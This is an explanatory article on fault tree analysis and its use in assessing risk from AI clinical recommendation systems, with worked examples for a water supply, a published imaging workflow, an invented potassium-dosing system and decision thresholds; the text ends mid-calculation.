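# Fault tree analysis of clinical recommendation systems that use AI

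## What is a fault tree, and what does it tell you?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted outcome back, through logic gates, to the failures that can cause it. Engineers have drawn fault trees for missiles, nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft since the 1960s. They write the outcome at the top, ask what would be enough to cause it, ask the same about each of those causes, and stop at failures they see no need to break down further. The finished tree shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the outcome. If engineers also have a probability for each failure, they can calculate how likely the outcome is and how much each failure contributes to it.

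The same reasoning works for software in a hospital. A clinical recommendation system is software that suggests a diagnosis, test, treatment or dose for a particular patient. Many such systems include a learned component, or model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The model uses data from the patient's record to produce a suggestion. A clinician then decides whether to accept it, sometimes with the help of a second program that compares the suggestion with fixed limits. A wrong suggestion, say for a dose of potassium, reaches the patient only if these later checks also fail. A fault tree records this kind of relation, and anyone who draws one has to decide whether the checks fail independently.

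### Origins

Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault tree analysis in 1962, according to Boeing, which then applied it to the Minuteman, an American intercontinental ballistic missile. H. A. Watson developed the technique there under a US Air Force contract to evaluate the missile's launch control system, and a later contract required fault trees to determine the probability of an inadvertent launch. Because such an event is too rare to estimate by counting past cases, analysts have to calculate its probability from the failures of parts, which are common enough to count.

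The nuclear industry adopted the method. From 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a short course on system safety for its staff and contractors. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) grew out of the course material and became the standard text. The space programme returned to the method late. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and in the meantime the agency relied on qualitative methods such as failure mode and effects analysis.

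In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works forwards to the effect of each failure on the system. This method is good at finding single failures that matter, but it considers them one at a time. To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from one outcome and works backwards to every combination of failures they can find that could cause it.

### Events and gates

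Vesely and colleagues use a small water supply as an example, which is enough to introduce all the terms. Water flows from an inexhaustible source to a reactor through two parallel pumps and a single valve. Either pump can supply the reactor alone, and the pipes never leak.

The top event is the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree, here "no water reaches the reactor". Its wording matters because the rest of the tree depends on it. Vesely and colleagues want a top event to specify what happens and when. In another of their examples, the top event is the rupture of a pressure tank after the start of pumping, not just "tank failure". Each tree covers only its own top event, so a second unwanted outcome, such as water flowing when it should not, needs a second tree.

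A basic event is a failure that the tree does not break down further and to which the analyst may give a probability. The water supply has three:

- V: the valve fails closed
- F: the first pump fails to run
- S: the second pump fails to run

The analyst chooses how far to break down each event. An analyst could break F down into a burnt-out motor, a seized bearing and a lost power supply, and then look for the causes of the burnt-out motor. If the aim is to calculate a probability, the handbook advises stopping at the level for which failure data exist.

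Gates connect the events. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) adds a third common type, the voting gate, whose output occurs if at least a set number of its inputs occur, such as two out of three.

The two basic gates, OR and AND, differ in whether their inputs cause the output. Vesely and colleagues insist that the inputs to an OR gate only restate the output in more detail. If two switches sit in series on a wire, for example, "switch 1 is open" is one of the forms that "no current" can take. The inputs to an AND gate together cause the output, and no single one of them amounts to it. An analyst who writes an AND gate is therefore claiming that something else has to go wrong before the failure occurs. This claim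 deserves more suspicion than a list of the forms a failure can take, because it makes the system look safe.

Now for the tree. An analyst who follows each pump's supply line back from the reactor might draw this:

- No water reaches the reactor (AND gate: both lines must fail)
  - No water arrives by way of the first pump (OR gate)
    - F: the first pump fails to run
    - V: the valve fails closed
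  - No water arrives by way of the second pump (OR gate)
    - S: the second pump fails to run
    - V: the valve fails closed

The drawing is correct, and the valve appears twice because both lines pass through it. But the drawing is misleading at a glance, because the AND gate directly under the top event makes the system seem to have a backup for everything.

### Reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets

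A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. F and V together form a cut set, because no water arrives when the first pump is dead and the valve is shut. But F is not needed, since the shut valve alone stops the water. A minimal cut set is a cut set that would no longer cause the top event if any of its basic events were removed. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

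Analysts can find the minimal cut sets mechanically with Boolean algebra, the algebra of things that either happen or do not. A plus sign stands for OR, a dot for AND, and T for the top event. Most of the rules look like school algebra, so brackets multiply out in the usual way, but two are different. The first is A · A = A, because "the valve fails closed and the valve fails closed" means only that the valve fails closed. The second is the rule of absorption, A + A · B = A. If A is enough by itself to cause T, then A together with B is not a new way for T to happen, and the analyst can strike it out.

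| Expression for T | What happened in this line |
|---|---|
| (F + V) · (S + V) | the tree as drawn |
| F · S + F · V + V · S + V · V | multiply out the brackets |
| F · S + F · V + V · S + V | V · V = V |
| F · S + V · S + V | V absorbs F · V |
| F · S + V | V absorbs V · S |

Two minimal cut sets remain. Either the valve fails closed, or both pumps fail. V is a single point of failure, which was hard to see in the drawing because V appeared under an AND gate.

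Vesely and colleagues admit that for a system of three parts, the exercise shows nothing that a look at the plumbing would not. It is useful for larger trees, where nobody can see the combinations. They also reduce a more tangled tree, which has five equations and repeats all three events, and get the same pair of sets whether they substitute from the top down or from the bottom up. This is because all correct trees for a given top event, however many there are, reduce to the same minimal cut sets. Two analysts who draw the same system differently can therefore compare these sets to check whether they really disagree.

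The list of sets is useful before anyone has a single probability. A common design rule demands that no single component failure shall disable the system, and a tree meets that rule exactly when it has no minimal cut set with one member. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues put the general point simply: small cut sets mark the places where a system is vulnerable. (The survey by Ahmed, Hasan and Tahar (2016), in *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis*, has this backwards, stating that a system is more resilient the fewer events its cut sets contain. A cut set with one event in it is the least resilient case there is.)

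The same algebra also gives the conditions for success. The opposite of "V, or both F and S" is "not V, and either not F or not S", so water reaches the reactor if the valve is open and at least one pump runs. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend working out these success paths to check a finished tree, because an engineer who knows the system will often notice a false claim that something works sooner than a failure missing from a list.

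### Putting probabilities in

Suppose now that each basic event has a probability. For an AND gate whose inputs are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other, the probability of the output is the product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If the inputs to an AND gate are not independent, the probability of its output is P(A) × P(B given A), not P(A) × P(B). If B occurs whenever A does, P(B given A) is 1, so the output is as likely as A alone and the second layer of protection does not reduce the risk.

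For an OR gate with independent inputs it is easiest to ask for the chance that nothing happens, and subtract it from 1:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Each additional input adds a factor to the formula. For two inputs, the formula multiplies out to P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). When both probabilities are small, the last term is tiny, and dropping it gives the rare event approximation, in which the analyst just adds the probabilities. The approximation is never too low, whether or not the events are independent, so any error is on the cautious side.

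For a whole tree, the approximation adds the probabilities of the minimal cut sets to estimate the probability of the top event. If the members of a set are independent, the set's probability is the product of theirs. For example, if each of the three failures in the water supply has an invented probability of 0.01, the valve contributes 0.01 and the pair of pumps contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for a sum of 0.0101. Subtracting the chance that both sets occur together, 0.000001, gives the exact figure of 0.010099.

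Stamatelatos and colleagues say the error of the sum is at most about 10 per cent when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and they advise a more exact method once the sum itself exceeds 0.1. With large probabilities, the sum can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. For example, two alternative failures with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would add up to 1.1. Inclusion–exclusion gives the exact probability for any number of sets. It adds the probabilities of the single sets, subtracts those of all pairs occurring together, adds back those of the triples, and so on.

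For most engineering purposes the difference does not matter, because the inputs are rough. Vesely and colleagues write, "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)". The figures for valves and pumps in the 1981 handbook are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the high estimate is often at least ten times the low one.

### When the same event appears twice

Calculating each gate from the ones below it, without doing the algebra first, gives a badly wrong answer for the water supply because both lines depend on the same valve. Each line fails if its pump or the valve fails, so the OR rule gives each line a failure probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. Multiplying the two lines' probabilities at the AND gate gives about 0.0004. The true figure is about 0.0101, some 25 times higher.

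The multiplication treated the two lines as independent, but one stuck valve shuts both. The calculation multiplied by 0.01 once for each line, as if the valve had to fail twice, and so underestimated the risk. Under an OR gate, a repeated event can make the calculation overestimate the risk, because it counts one failure as two alternatives.

There are two ways to get it right. One is to reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets first, as above, so that V · V becomes V before any number goes in. The other is to split the problem on the repeated event. With probability 0.01 the valve has failed, and then the top event is certain. With probability 0.99 the valve is open, and then the top event needs both pumps to fail:

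0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099

The two cases cannot occur together, so the analyst can add their probabilities without correction. Binary decision diagrams, a newer technique for solving fault trees, repeat this split for one event after another and give the exact probability even when individual failures are likely.

Both remedies work only if the analyst notices that the event is the same. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against giving one failure two names. If one engineer labels the valve V1 when drawing the first supply line, and another labels it V2 when drawing the second, the algebra treats V1 and V2 as separate events. It yields four minimal cut sets, {F, S}, {F, V2}, {V1, S} and {V1, V2}, each with two members. The valve is still a single point of failure, but the analysis no longer shows it, and the calculated probability is back at 0.0004.

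A common cause is one event that defeats several supposedly separate parts or checks at once. Unlike a repeated event, it may not appear in the fault tree at all. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant. Such causes can account for nearly all of the risk. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues analyse a design for a sealed container whose seals can fail in two ways. They can fail separately, which requires the failure of a metal seal, a plug and two out of three compression seals, or together, through a shared cause combined with the failure of a contamination tape. With their illustrative figures, the separate failures have a joint probability of about 3 in a trillion, and the shared route has a probability of 1 in a million. Leaving out the shared route would have made the calculated risk more than 300,000 times too low. The same difficulty arises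 when one model checks another, because a single cause may defeat both.

### Which failures matter most

Minimal cut sets can first be ranked by size. If every component fails with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, then a set with one member has that probability, a set with two has 1 in a million, and a set with three has 1 in a billion. Single points of failure then account for nearly all of the probability of system failure. But this ranking can be wrong when some components are much more reliable than others.

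Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, offer a hypothetical fire protection system that makes the point. The system fails if it cannot detect a fire or cannot suppress one. Detection fails only if both of two sensors fail. Suppression fails if there is no water, if the sprinkler nozzles are blocked, or if nothing triggers the sprinklers. The last of these requires the automatic trigger to fail and the remote control to be out of action too, either because its communications channel has broken down or because a cyber attack has blocked the channel. Multiplying out the probabilities that they assign to the basic events gives five minimal cut sets:

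| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| both sensors fail (0.2 × 0.1) | 0.02 | 66% |
| automatic trigger fails and channel breaks down (0.05 × 0.1) | 0.005 | 16% |
| automatic trigger fails and attack blocks channel (0.05 × 0.05) | 0.0025 | 8% |
| nozzles are blocked | 0.002 | 7% |
| there is no water | 0.001 | 3% |

The sum is 0.0305, against an exact value of 0.0300. The system's two single points of failure, the nozzles and the water, together account for only a tenth of the total. Two thirds comes from a pair of sensors that back each other up but are both unreliable. Redundant parts can leave more risk than a single part if they are unreliable enough. Someone who looked only for single points of failure would have spent money on the nozzles and the water instead of the sensors.

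The usual measure of a basic event's importance is its Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing that basic event. It equals the sum of those sets' probabilities divided by the probability of the top event. With the sum of 0.0305 as the divisor, each sensor has an importance of 66 per cent. The automatic trigger belongs to two sets, with shares of 16 and 8 per cent, which add up to about 25 per cent before rounding. The importances of all the basic events add up to more than 100 per cent because a set with two members counts in full towards both. This is correct, since fixing either sensor would eliminate the whole contribution of the set they share.

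Importances tend to be very uneven. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability, and the importances fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude. So an analyst can often identify the most important failures with some confidence, even when the probabilities are too rough to support a figure for the top event.

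A low Fussell-Vesely importance, however, can mean either that a failure does little harm or that it is disastrous but rare, and the two cases call for different responses. To tell them apart, the analyst can set the probability of the event to 1 and recalculate the tree. Blocked nozzles have an importance of 7 per cent and a broken communications channel 16 per cent. If the channel is certain to be down, the chance that the fire protection fails rises from 0.03 to about 0.07, but if the nozzles are certain to be blocked, it rises to 1. The low figure for the nozzles therefore depends entirely on the estimate that they are blocked only 2 times in 1,000, and it can be trusted if somebody has inspected them often enough to support that estimate.

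## How do you draw the tree for a system that recommends treatment?

Radiotherapy departments already have a procedure for questions like this, developed by Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. In *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) observe that errors in radiotherapy come far more often from flaws in the process, from first consultation to last treatment, than from faulty machines. They therefore ask clinics to analyse the whole process by mapping its steps, scoring the ways each step can fail, drawing fault trees to see how failures spread, and then deciding where to put checks.

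Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, apply this procedure to a process that contains a learned model. They work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital and draw an analogy with proton therapy. A proton therapy facility has many components that may fail at any time, and some of its equipment may not be certified as a medical device. Clinics still treat patients safely with it because they manage the risks of the whole treatment process. Mercolli and colleagues think clinics can handle an unreliable model in the same way.

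### A published example from medical imaging

In the process map, a scanner produces an image, such as a PET/CT scan of a cancer patient, and software reconstructs it. A model then marks organs or possible tumours. A physician, or a board of several, interprets the model's output and decides on the treatment, so the model never acts on the patient directly.

Next come the scores. For each way a step can fail, the clinic gives three marks from 1 to 10: occurrence (how often the failure happens), severity (how much harm it does) and detectability (how hard it is to notice, so that 10 is the worst mark). Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. In the first round the clinic pretends that it has no checks in place, so that existing habits do not bias the result. These are some of the scores that Mercolli and colleagues assign:

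| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network fails during data transfer | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input is unsuitable for the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Physician misreads the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Wrong model output misleads the physician | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

A model is not robust if small changes in its input can produce a wrong output. Mercolli and colleagues showed that a model can test well and still have this flaw. They trained a model to outline livers, using CT images from 131 patients, and it did well on images it had not seen. They then altered one of these images very slightly, in the direction that would most increase the model's error. A person would hardly see the change, but the outline became clearly worse. Nobody is likely to attack a hospital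 scan in this way, so they give the failure an occurrence score of only 3. But they assume that a clinic that knows nothing about the model's robustness has to expect errors that nobody notices, such as a missed tumour. They therefore give it 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, and it has the highest score in the table.

Mercolli and colleagues warn that their example is generic and that no clinic should copy the numbers. They also doubt whether multiplying the three marks is meaningful, and with good reason. Huq and colleagues tie each mark for occurrence and detectability to a rough percentage, and the steps between marks are closer to logarithmic than to equal. An occurrence of 3 means about 0.05 per cent. A detectability of 10 means that more than 20 per cent of failures go unnoticed, and a 4 means 1 per cent. So the non-robust model produces an unnoticed error in more than 1 case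 in 10,000, while the physician's misreading goes unnoticed in about 1 case in 200,000. The first is at least 20 times as likely as the second, but its score is only twice as high, and the small difference in severity does not explain the gap. (The journal version, by Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, misdescribes the scale, giving a 10 to failures that staff detect in at most 20 per cent of cases. On the original scale, staff could detect nearly 80 per cent of them and the mark would still be 10.)

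The occurrence marks are also inconsistent as probabilities. The three causes of wrong model output in the table have marks of 1, 2 and 3, which stand for probabilities that add up to about 0.08 per cent. But the last row gives wrong model output itself a 6, which stands for between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. This mismatch can go unnoticed in a list of failures, but in a fault tree the probability of wrong output is calculated from the probabilities of its causes, so the two figures would have to agree.

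### What their tree implies

The top event in the Bern example is that the patient receives the wrong treatment. Mercolli and colleagues leave some branches unfinished to keep the drawing simple. The part that concerns the model comes to this:

- The patient receives the wrong treatment (OR gate)
  - Staff administer the treatment wrongly
  - The prescription is wrong (AND gate)
    - The model's output is wrong or incomplete (OR gate)
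      - Something is wrong with the input
      - Something is wrong with the model
    - The physicians do not notice the error

Input problems include random variation between scans, the wrong data format and an incomplete transfer. The model may also be unsuited to the task or perform worse than expected.

The branch for the model has two minimal cut sets. Each combines a problem, either with the input or with the model, with the physicians' failure to notice it. If the physicians noticed every error, no wrong output could lead to a wrong prescription, however bad the model was. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that a clinic could in principle concentrate all its quality control on the physicians' step. That would lower the model's detectability score of 10 in the second round of scoring. They regard this as proof that even an unreliable model can be part of a safe process, and add that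 a clinic can always fit a model into its work, no matter how robust the model is.

They are more cautious when they discuss practice. In the 2022 version they point out that only one step would then stand between a model failure and the patient, and that several barriers are generally better than one. In the 2024 version they recommend several AND gates, and suggest more training, more time for reading the data, and a rule that two people sign off each decision. Huq and colleagues had already argued against relying on one check. A single check at the end covers many earlier steps at once, which looks efficient, but the patient has no protection if it fails. It also finds errors late, when staff have already wasted work on them and have to search for the step that went wrong.

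The suggested measures differ in strength. Huq and colleagues rank safeguards in six classes, partly following a list meant mainly for medication errors. From strongest to weakest, the classes are (1) devices that make the wrong action impossible, (2) automation, (3) standard protocols, (4) independent double checks, (5) rules and policies, and (6) education, which ranks last because even well-trained people fail. A second signature therefore belongs in the fourth class and training in the sixth.

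The tree does not support the conclusion that a clinic can always make the process safe. An AND gate shows that a second failure is necessary, but not how likely that failure is. Mercolli and colleagues gave the model's errors the worst possible score for detectability, then proposed relying on people to detect them. They did not estimate how much this would improve the score, and that estimate has to come from studies of clinicians at work.

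A problem with the input is harder to deal with, because it can also cause the physicians' failure to notice. Suppose the scan belongs to another patient. The model correctly marks the tumours in it, and the physicians look at the same scan and agree. This single error has caused both events in the cut set. The AND gate gives no protection against errors of this kind, and the tree as drawn does not show that.

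### Why so few other examples exist

Published fault trees of clinical AI are rare, and this one may be the only example. Radiotherapy departments draw fault trees for processes that don't include a model. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments for radiation therapy* (Kornek, Menichelli and colleagues, 2023) describes software that displays the possible failures of a treatment as fault trees, and *Intraoperative radiation therapy with 50 kV x‐rays* includes a tree for radiation given during surgery. But when the process includes a model, risk analysts nearly always stop at failure mode and effects analysis, the scoring step.

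Regulation may be part of the reason. According to *PFL* (2023), a paper on a logic for fault trees, the US aviation and nuclear regulators require fault trees. Huq and colleagues recall that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them since 2001 to do one proactive risk assessment of a high-risk procedure each year. The commission left the method open but clearly expected failure mode and effects analysis, and published a manual on it.

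Existing analyses tend to find the danger where people handle the model's output. *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (2025) rated the technical parts of the workflow as low risk and the points where people interact with it as higher risk. The main worries were that staff could not correctly judge the output for cases unlike the model's training data, and that they would lose their skills. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* reports a similar result from an earlier analysis of an automated planning tool. Of the 290 possible failures it identified, the largest group was in the steps where people edit, review and upload the software's outlines.

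A clinic can use these lists to decide where to look, but each row describes only one failure, so the lists do not show whether the software's failure and the reviewer's failure have a common cause. Some newer schemes trace the route from a fault to the patient. *From model failure to system harm* divides this route into five stages: a fault in the data or design, a wrong output, a clinician's response, a change in care, and harm. It includes a safeguard for each stage. The stages describe a sequence of events but do not specify which combinations of failures are enough to cause the harm, whereas the gates of a fault tree would. An analyst who wants to identify those combinations for a recommendation system has to draw a new tree.

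### A tree for potassium doses

Potassium is a useful example because too little and too much are both dangerous. The heart needs blood potassium to stay within a narrow range, and a large excess can stop it.

The example in this section uses an invented hospital system and invented numbers. The system reads a patient's record, including the latest potassium level and kidney function, and recommends a dose of potassium. A clinician confirms or rejects the recommendation. A rule-based program then compares the dose with limits that depend on the same blood results, and blocks the dose if it exceeds them.

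The top event is that the patient receives a harmful dose of potassium that the system recommended. Failing to give potassium to a patient who needs it is a different top event with its own tree. That tree may well have fewer AND gates, because when the system recommends nothing, the clinician has no recommendation to question and the program has no dose to check.

The analyst starts with the top event, the harmful dose, and asks what has to happen for it to occur. The system has to recommend the dose, the clinician has to confirm it, and the rule-based program has to let it through. All three are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate.

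Then the analyst asks how each of the three could come about. The system can recommend a harmful dose because the record is wrong or because the model makes an error on correct data. The clinician can confirm the dose by overlooking an error that the record would have revealed, or because the record is wrong and the dose looks right. The program can let it through for the same two reasons. This gives four basic events:

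- D: the record contains wrong data that make a harmful dose look right
- M: the model recommends a harmful dose although the data are correct
- C: the clinician misses the error
- R: the rule-based dose check misses the error

The tree looks like this:

- The patient receives a harmful dose (AND gate)
  - The system recommends it (OR gate)
    - M: the model makes an error on correct data
    - D: the record is wrong
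  - The clinician confirms it (OR gate)
    - C: the clinician misses the error
    - D: the record is wrong
  - The rule-based program lets it through (OR gate)
    - R: the dose check misses the error
    - D: the record is wrong

The tree has the same shape as the one for the two pumps and the valve, with the record in place of the valve. D could occur, for example, if the laboratory files another patient's blood result under this patient's name. The record shows a potassium level of 2.8 millimoles per litre, which is too low, while the patient's real level is 5.0, at the upper end of normal. The model recommends a large dose of potassium, which would be right for 2.8. The clinician looks up the level, sees 2.8 and confirms the dose. The program finds that the dose is within the limits for 2.8. The patient therefore receives a dose that could be fatal, even though the model, the clinician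 and the program all worked as intended.

In the notation used for the water supply, the tree reduces as follows:

| Expression for T | What happened in this line |
|---|---|
| (M + D) · (C + D) · (R + D) | the tree as drawn |
| (M · C + M · D + D · C + D · D) · (R + D) | multiply out the first two brackets |
| (M · C + M · D + D · C + D) · (R + D) | D · D = D |
| (M · C + D) · (R + D) | D absorbs M · D and D · C |
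| M · C · R + M · C · D + D · R + D · D | multiply out the remaining brackets |
| M · C · R + M · C · D + D · R + D | D · D = D |
| M · C · R + D | D absorbs M · C · D and D · R |

The system has two minimal cut sets. In the first, the model, the clinician and the dose check all fail on the same recommendation. The second contains only D, a wrong record, which makes D a single point of failure, as the valve was.

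Negating the result gives the condition for safety, which is that the record is right and at least one of the model, the clinician and the dose check performs correctly. This is the version to show to a nurse or pharmacist who knows the ward. They will probably accept the second part but object to the first, because they can remember catching a wrong record. The objection is fair, and the tree can include it once the basic calculation is clear.

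### The numbers

Suppose that the basic events have these invented probabilities for each recommendation:

- D = 0.0005, so 1 record in 2,000 is wrong in a way that matters
- M = 0.02, so the model recommends a harmful dose in 1 case in 50 when the data are correct
- C = 0.05, so the clinician misses 1 error in 20
- R = 0.05, so the dose check also misses 1 error in 20

Real values would be hard to find. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the recommendations, so it gives no real value to replace the invented C. A clinic that introduces a new system usually has to guess at first. In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) admit that a risk analysis made without experience of a treatment relies on imagination and estimates.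 They therefore recorded every irregularity during their first year of using AI to adapt radiotherapy to new scans.

With the invented values, the calculation is short. If M, C and R are independent, the first cut set has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The second has a probability of 0.0005. Their sum is 0.00055, or 1 harmful dose in about 1,800 recommendations. Splitting on whether the record is wrong gives the exact figure:

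0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0.00005 = 0.000549975

An analyst who worked up the tree gate by gate would get a probability that is far too low. The OR rule gives the three brackets probabilities of about 0.0205, 0.0505 and 0.0505. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives about 0.00005, a tenth of the correct figure, because the product includes the probability of the wrong record three times, just as it included the valve's twice.

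With the same invented numbers, the record is wrong in 50 of every 100,000 recommendations, and all 50 lead to a harmful dose. In the other 99,950, the model makes about 2,000 errors. The clinician misses about 100 of these, and the dose check misses 5 of the 100. The total is 55 harmful doses, of which 50, or 91 per cent, come from wrong records. Model errors are 40 times as common as wrong records but cause only 9 per cent of the harmful doses, because the two checks stop 399 out of every 400 model errors.

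This changes what is worth improving:

| Change to the invented example | Chance of a harmful dose | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00055 | |
| Model errs half as often | 0.000525 | 4.5% |
| Model never errs | 0.0005 | 9% |
| Another check of the same record, which misses 1 error in 20 | 0.0005025 | 9% |
| Wrong records are half as common | 0.0003 | 45% |

Even a perfect model would remove only 9 per cent of the risk, while halving the number of wrong records would remove five times as much. So even if a developer correctly reports that a new version of the model makes half as many errors, the risk to patients on the ward would barely change.

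The existing checks are still useful. Without the clinician and the dose check, every model error would reach a patient, and the chance of a harmful dose would be about 0.02, some 37 times as high as it is with them. But they can do little to reduce the risk further, because the remaining errors are mainly of a kind they cannot detect.

The table also assumes that C and R stay the same when M changes, which is more believable for small changes in M than for large ones. If the model were wrong every time, the formula would give a chance of harm of only 0.003, which assumes that a clinician who saw only bad recommendations would still catch 19 out of 20 of them. The clinician might instead stop trusting the system, or tire of correcting it.

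### When a check can catch a wrong record

The tree makes the simplifying assumption that D always defeats every check. In practice, a clinician who has just examined the patient may doubt a potassium level that does not fit, and the rule-based program may have an absolute ceiling that applies whatever the blood results are. A careful analyst would therefore multiply D by the chance that a wrong record gets past both the clinician and the program, which is 1 in the basic example.

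If the clinician and the program together stopped half of the harmful doses that wrong records produce, the total risk would fall to 0.0003, and wrong records would still account for 83 per cent of it. They would have to stop nine out of ten before wrong records and the triple failure contributed equally, at 0.00005 each. These numbers are invented, and wrong records would also stop being the main risk if they were ten times rarer to begin with, which is a reason to measure D before arguing about the model.

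The potassium system has two checks on its output but none on its input, which a schematic fault tree by Huq and colleagues suggests is a gap. Their tree has four inputs to a calculation, each with its own quality control, so an input error gets into the calculation only if its control fails too. The tree also includes a check on the output.

An input check would have to use something other than the record. Suppose that a nurse tests a fresh blood sample before giving the dose, that D consists entirely of wrong potassium levels, and that the test misses 1 in 20 of them. A harmful dose from a wrong record then requires two failures, with a combined probability of 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000025. The total falls by 86 per cent, from 0.00055 to 0.000075. A check that was equally good at spotting errors but read the same record reduced the total by 9 per cent. Testing fresh blood would delay every dose,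 and the delay would harm some patients.

Simpler measures help with some wrong data. Mahadevaiah, RV and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, advise hospitals to test a new system with incorrect and incomplete data before accepting it, and expect it to make no inappropriate recommendations. A system can pass this test when a value is missing or impossible, but not when the record shows 2.8, the patient's real level is 5.0, and everything else in the record is consistent with either. They also advise hospitals to check that the system and the local record have matching fields and define clinical terms in the same way, since a mismatch could corrupt every patient's data at once.

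Automated radiotherapy planning has a similar weak point. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* examines a prototype that outlines the organs and plans the radiation by itself for prostate and cervical cancer, but the user still has to enter the prescription and choose the treatment targets. A wrong entry corresponds to D. The software can produce a faultless plan from it, and a reviewer who compares the plan only with the user's entries will find no discrepancy.

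## What counts as a failure when the output is a probability?

Each basic event in the potassium tree, such as a wrong record or a clinician missing the error, either happens or does not. Many clinical models instead estimate a probability, such as a 12 per cent risk that a patient has a serious infection. That number alone is neither a success nor a failure, so someone has to decide which outputs count as errors before the model can go into a fault tree.

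### From a score to an error

Classifying a probability as correct or as an error takes two steps. First, the hospital sets a threshold above which the system recommends an action, such as treatment. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the system recommends treatment for a patient with an estimated risk of 12 per cent but not for one with a risk of 8 per cent. Second, someone compares the recommendation with a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of what the patient had, such as a pathologist's report on a tumour after surgery. If the system recommended nothing for a patient who was ill, it made an error of omission. If it recommended treatment for a patient who was well, it made an error of commission. Otherwise, the output was correct.

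*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the model classified 578 of 894 women as high-risk, which would support more extensive surgery. Of these women, 164 had a benign tumour, so their classifications were errors of commission. The other 316 women included 20 with cancer, whose classifications were errors of omission. The model's sensitivity, the share of women with cancer it classified as high-risk, was 414 out of 434, or 95 per cent. Its specificity, the share of women with benign tumours it classified as low-risk, was 296 out of 460, or 64 per cent.

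How bad an error is depends on what clinicians do in response to the prediction. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death among patients in neurological intensive care. In an outside test, nearly 70 per cent of the patients it classed as high risk survived. Such errors waste staff time if a high score leads to closer monitoring, but they could be fatal if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. The paper warns against using the threshold to decide on withdrawal.

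Omissions and commissions therefore belong in separate fault trees. The top event is "an ill patient goes untreated" in the first and "a well patient receives a harmful treatment" in the second. As in the potassium example, the tree for omissions may have fewer checks. A single tree with the top event "the model is wrong" would mix two harms that differ in size and safeguards.

### Moving the threshold

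Take an invented group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and a model that the hospital can run at either of two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Ill patients identified | 40 | 45 |
| Errors of omission | 10 | 5 |
| Errors of commission | 95 | 190 |
| Recommendations that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 45 of 235 (19%) |

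Lowering the threshold halves the model's probability of an omission, from 0.010 to 0.005 per patient, and doubles its probability of a false recommendation, from 0.095 to 0.190. An analyst who had drawn only the omission tree would report that the system had become twice as safe, because the increase appears only in the commission tree. To reduce both errors at once, the hospital would need a model that is better at telling ill patients from well ones.

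ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) reports a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of 61 per cent at a threshold of 6 per cent, compared with 76 and 90 per cent at a threshold of 50 per cent. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the model missed no cancers because it classed practically every woman as high risk. The paper concludes that a risk model has no single sensitivity. An analyst therefore cannot use a manufacturer's sensitivity figure in a fault tree unless the manufacturer also gives the threshold.

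The harms of the two errors determine where the threshold should be. Wynants and colleagues illustrate this with rough estimates of how many women out of 100 would die or suffer severe illness in each case: 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they detect and treat it, 5 if they operate on a benign tumour, and none if they leave a benign tumour alone. For a woman whose risk of cancer is p, the expected harm is then:

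- with the operation: 15 × p + 5 × (1 − p)
- without it: 95 × p

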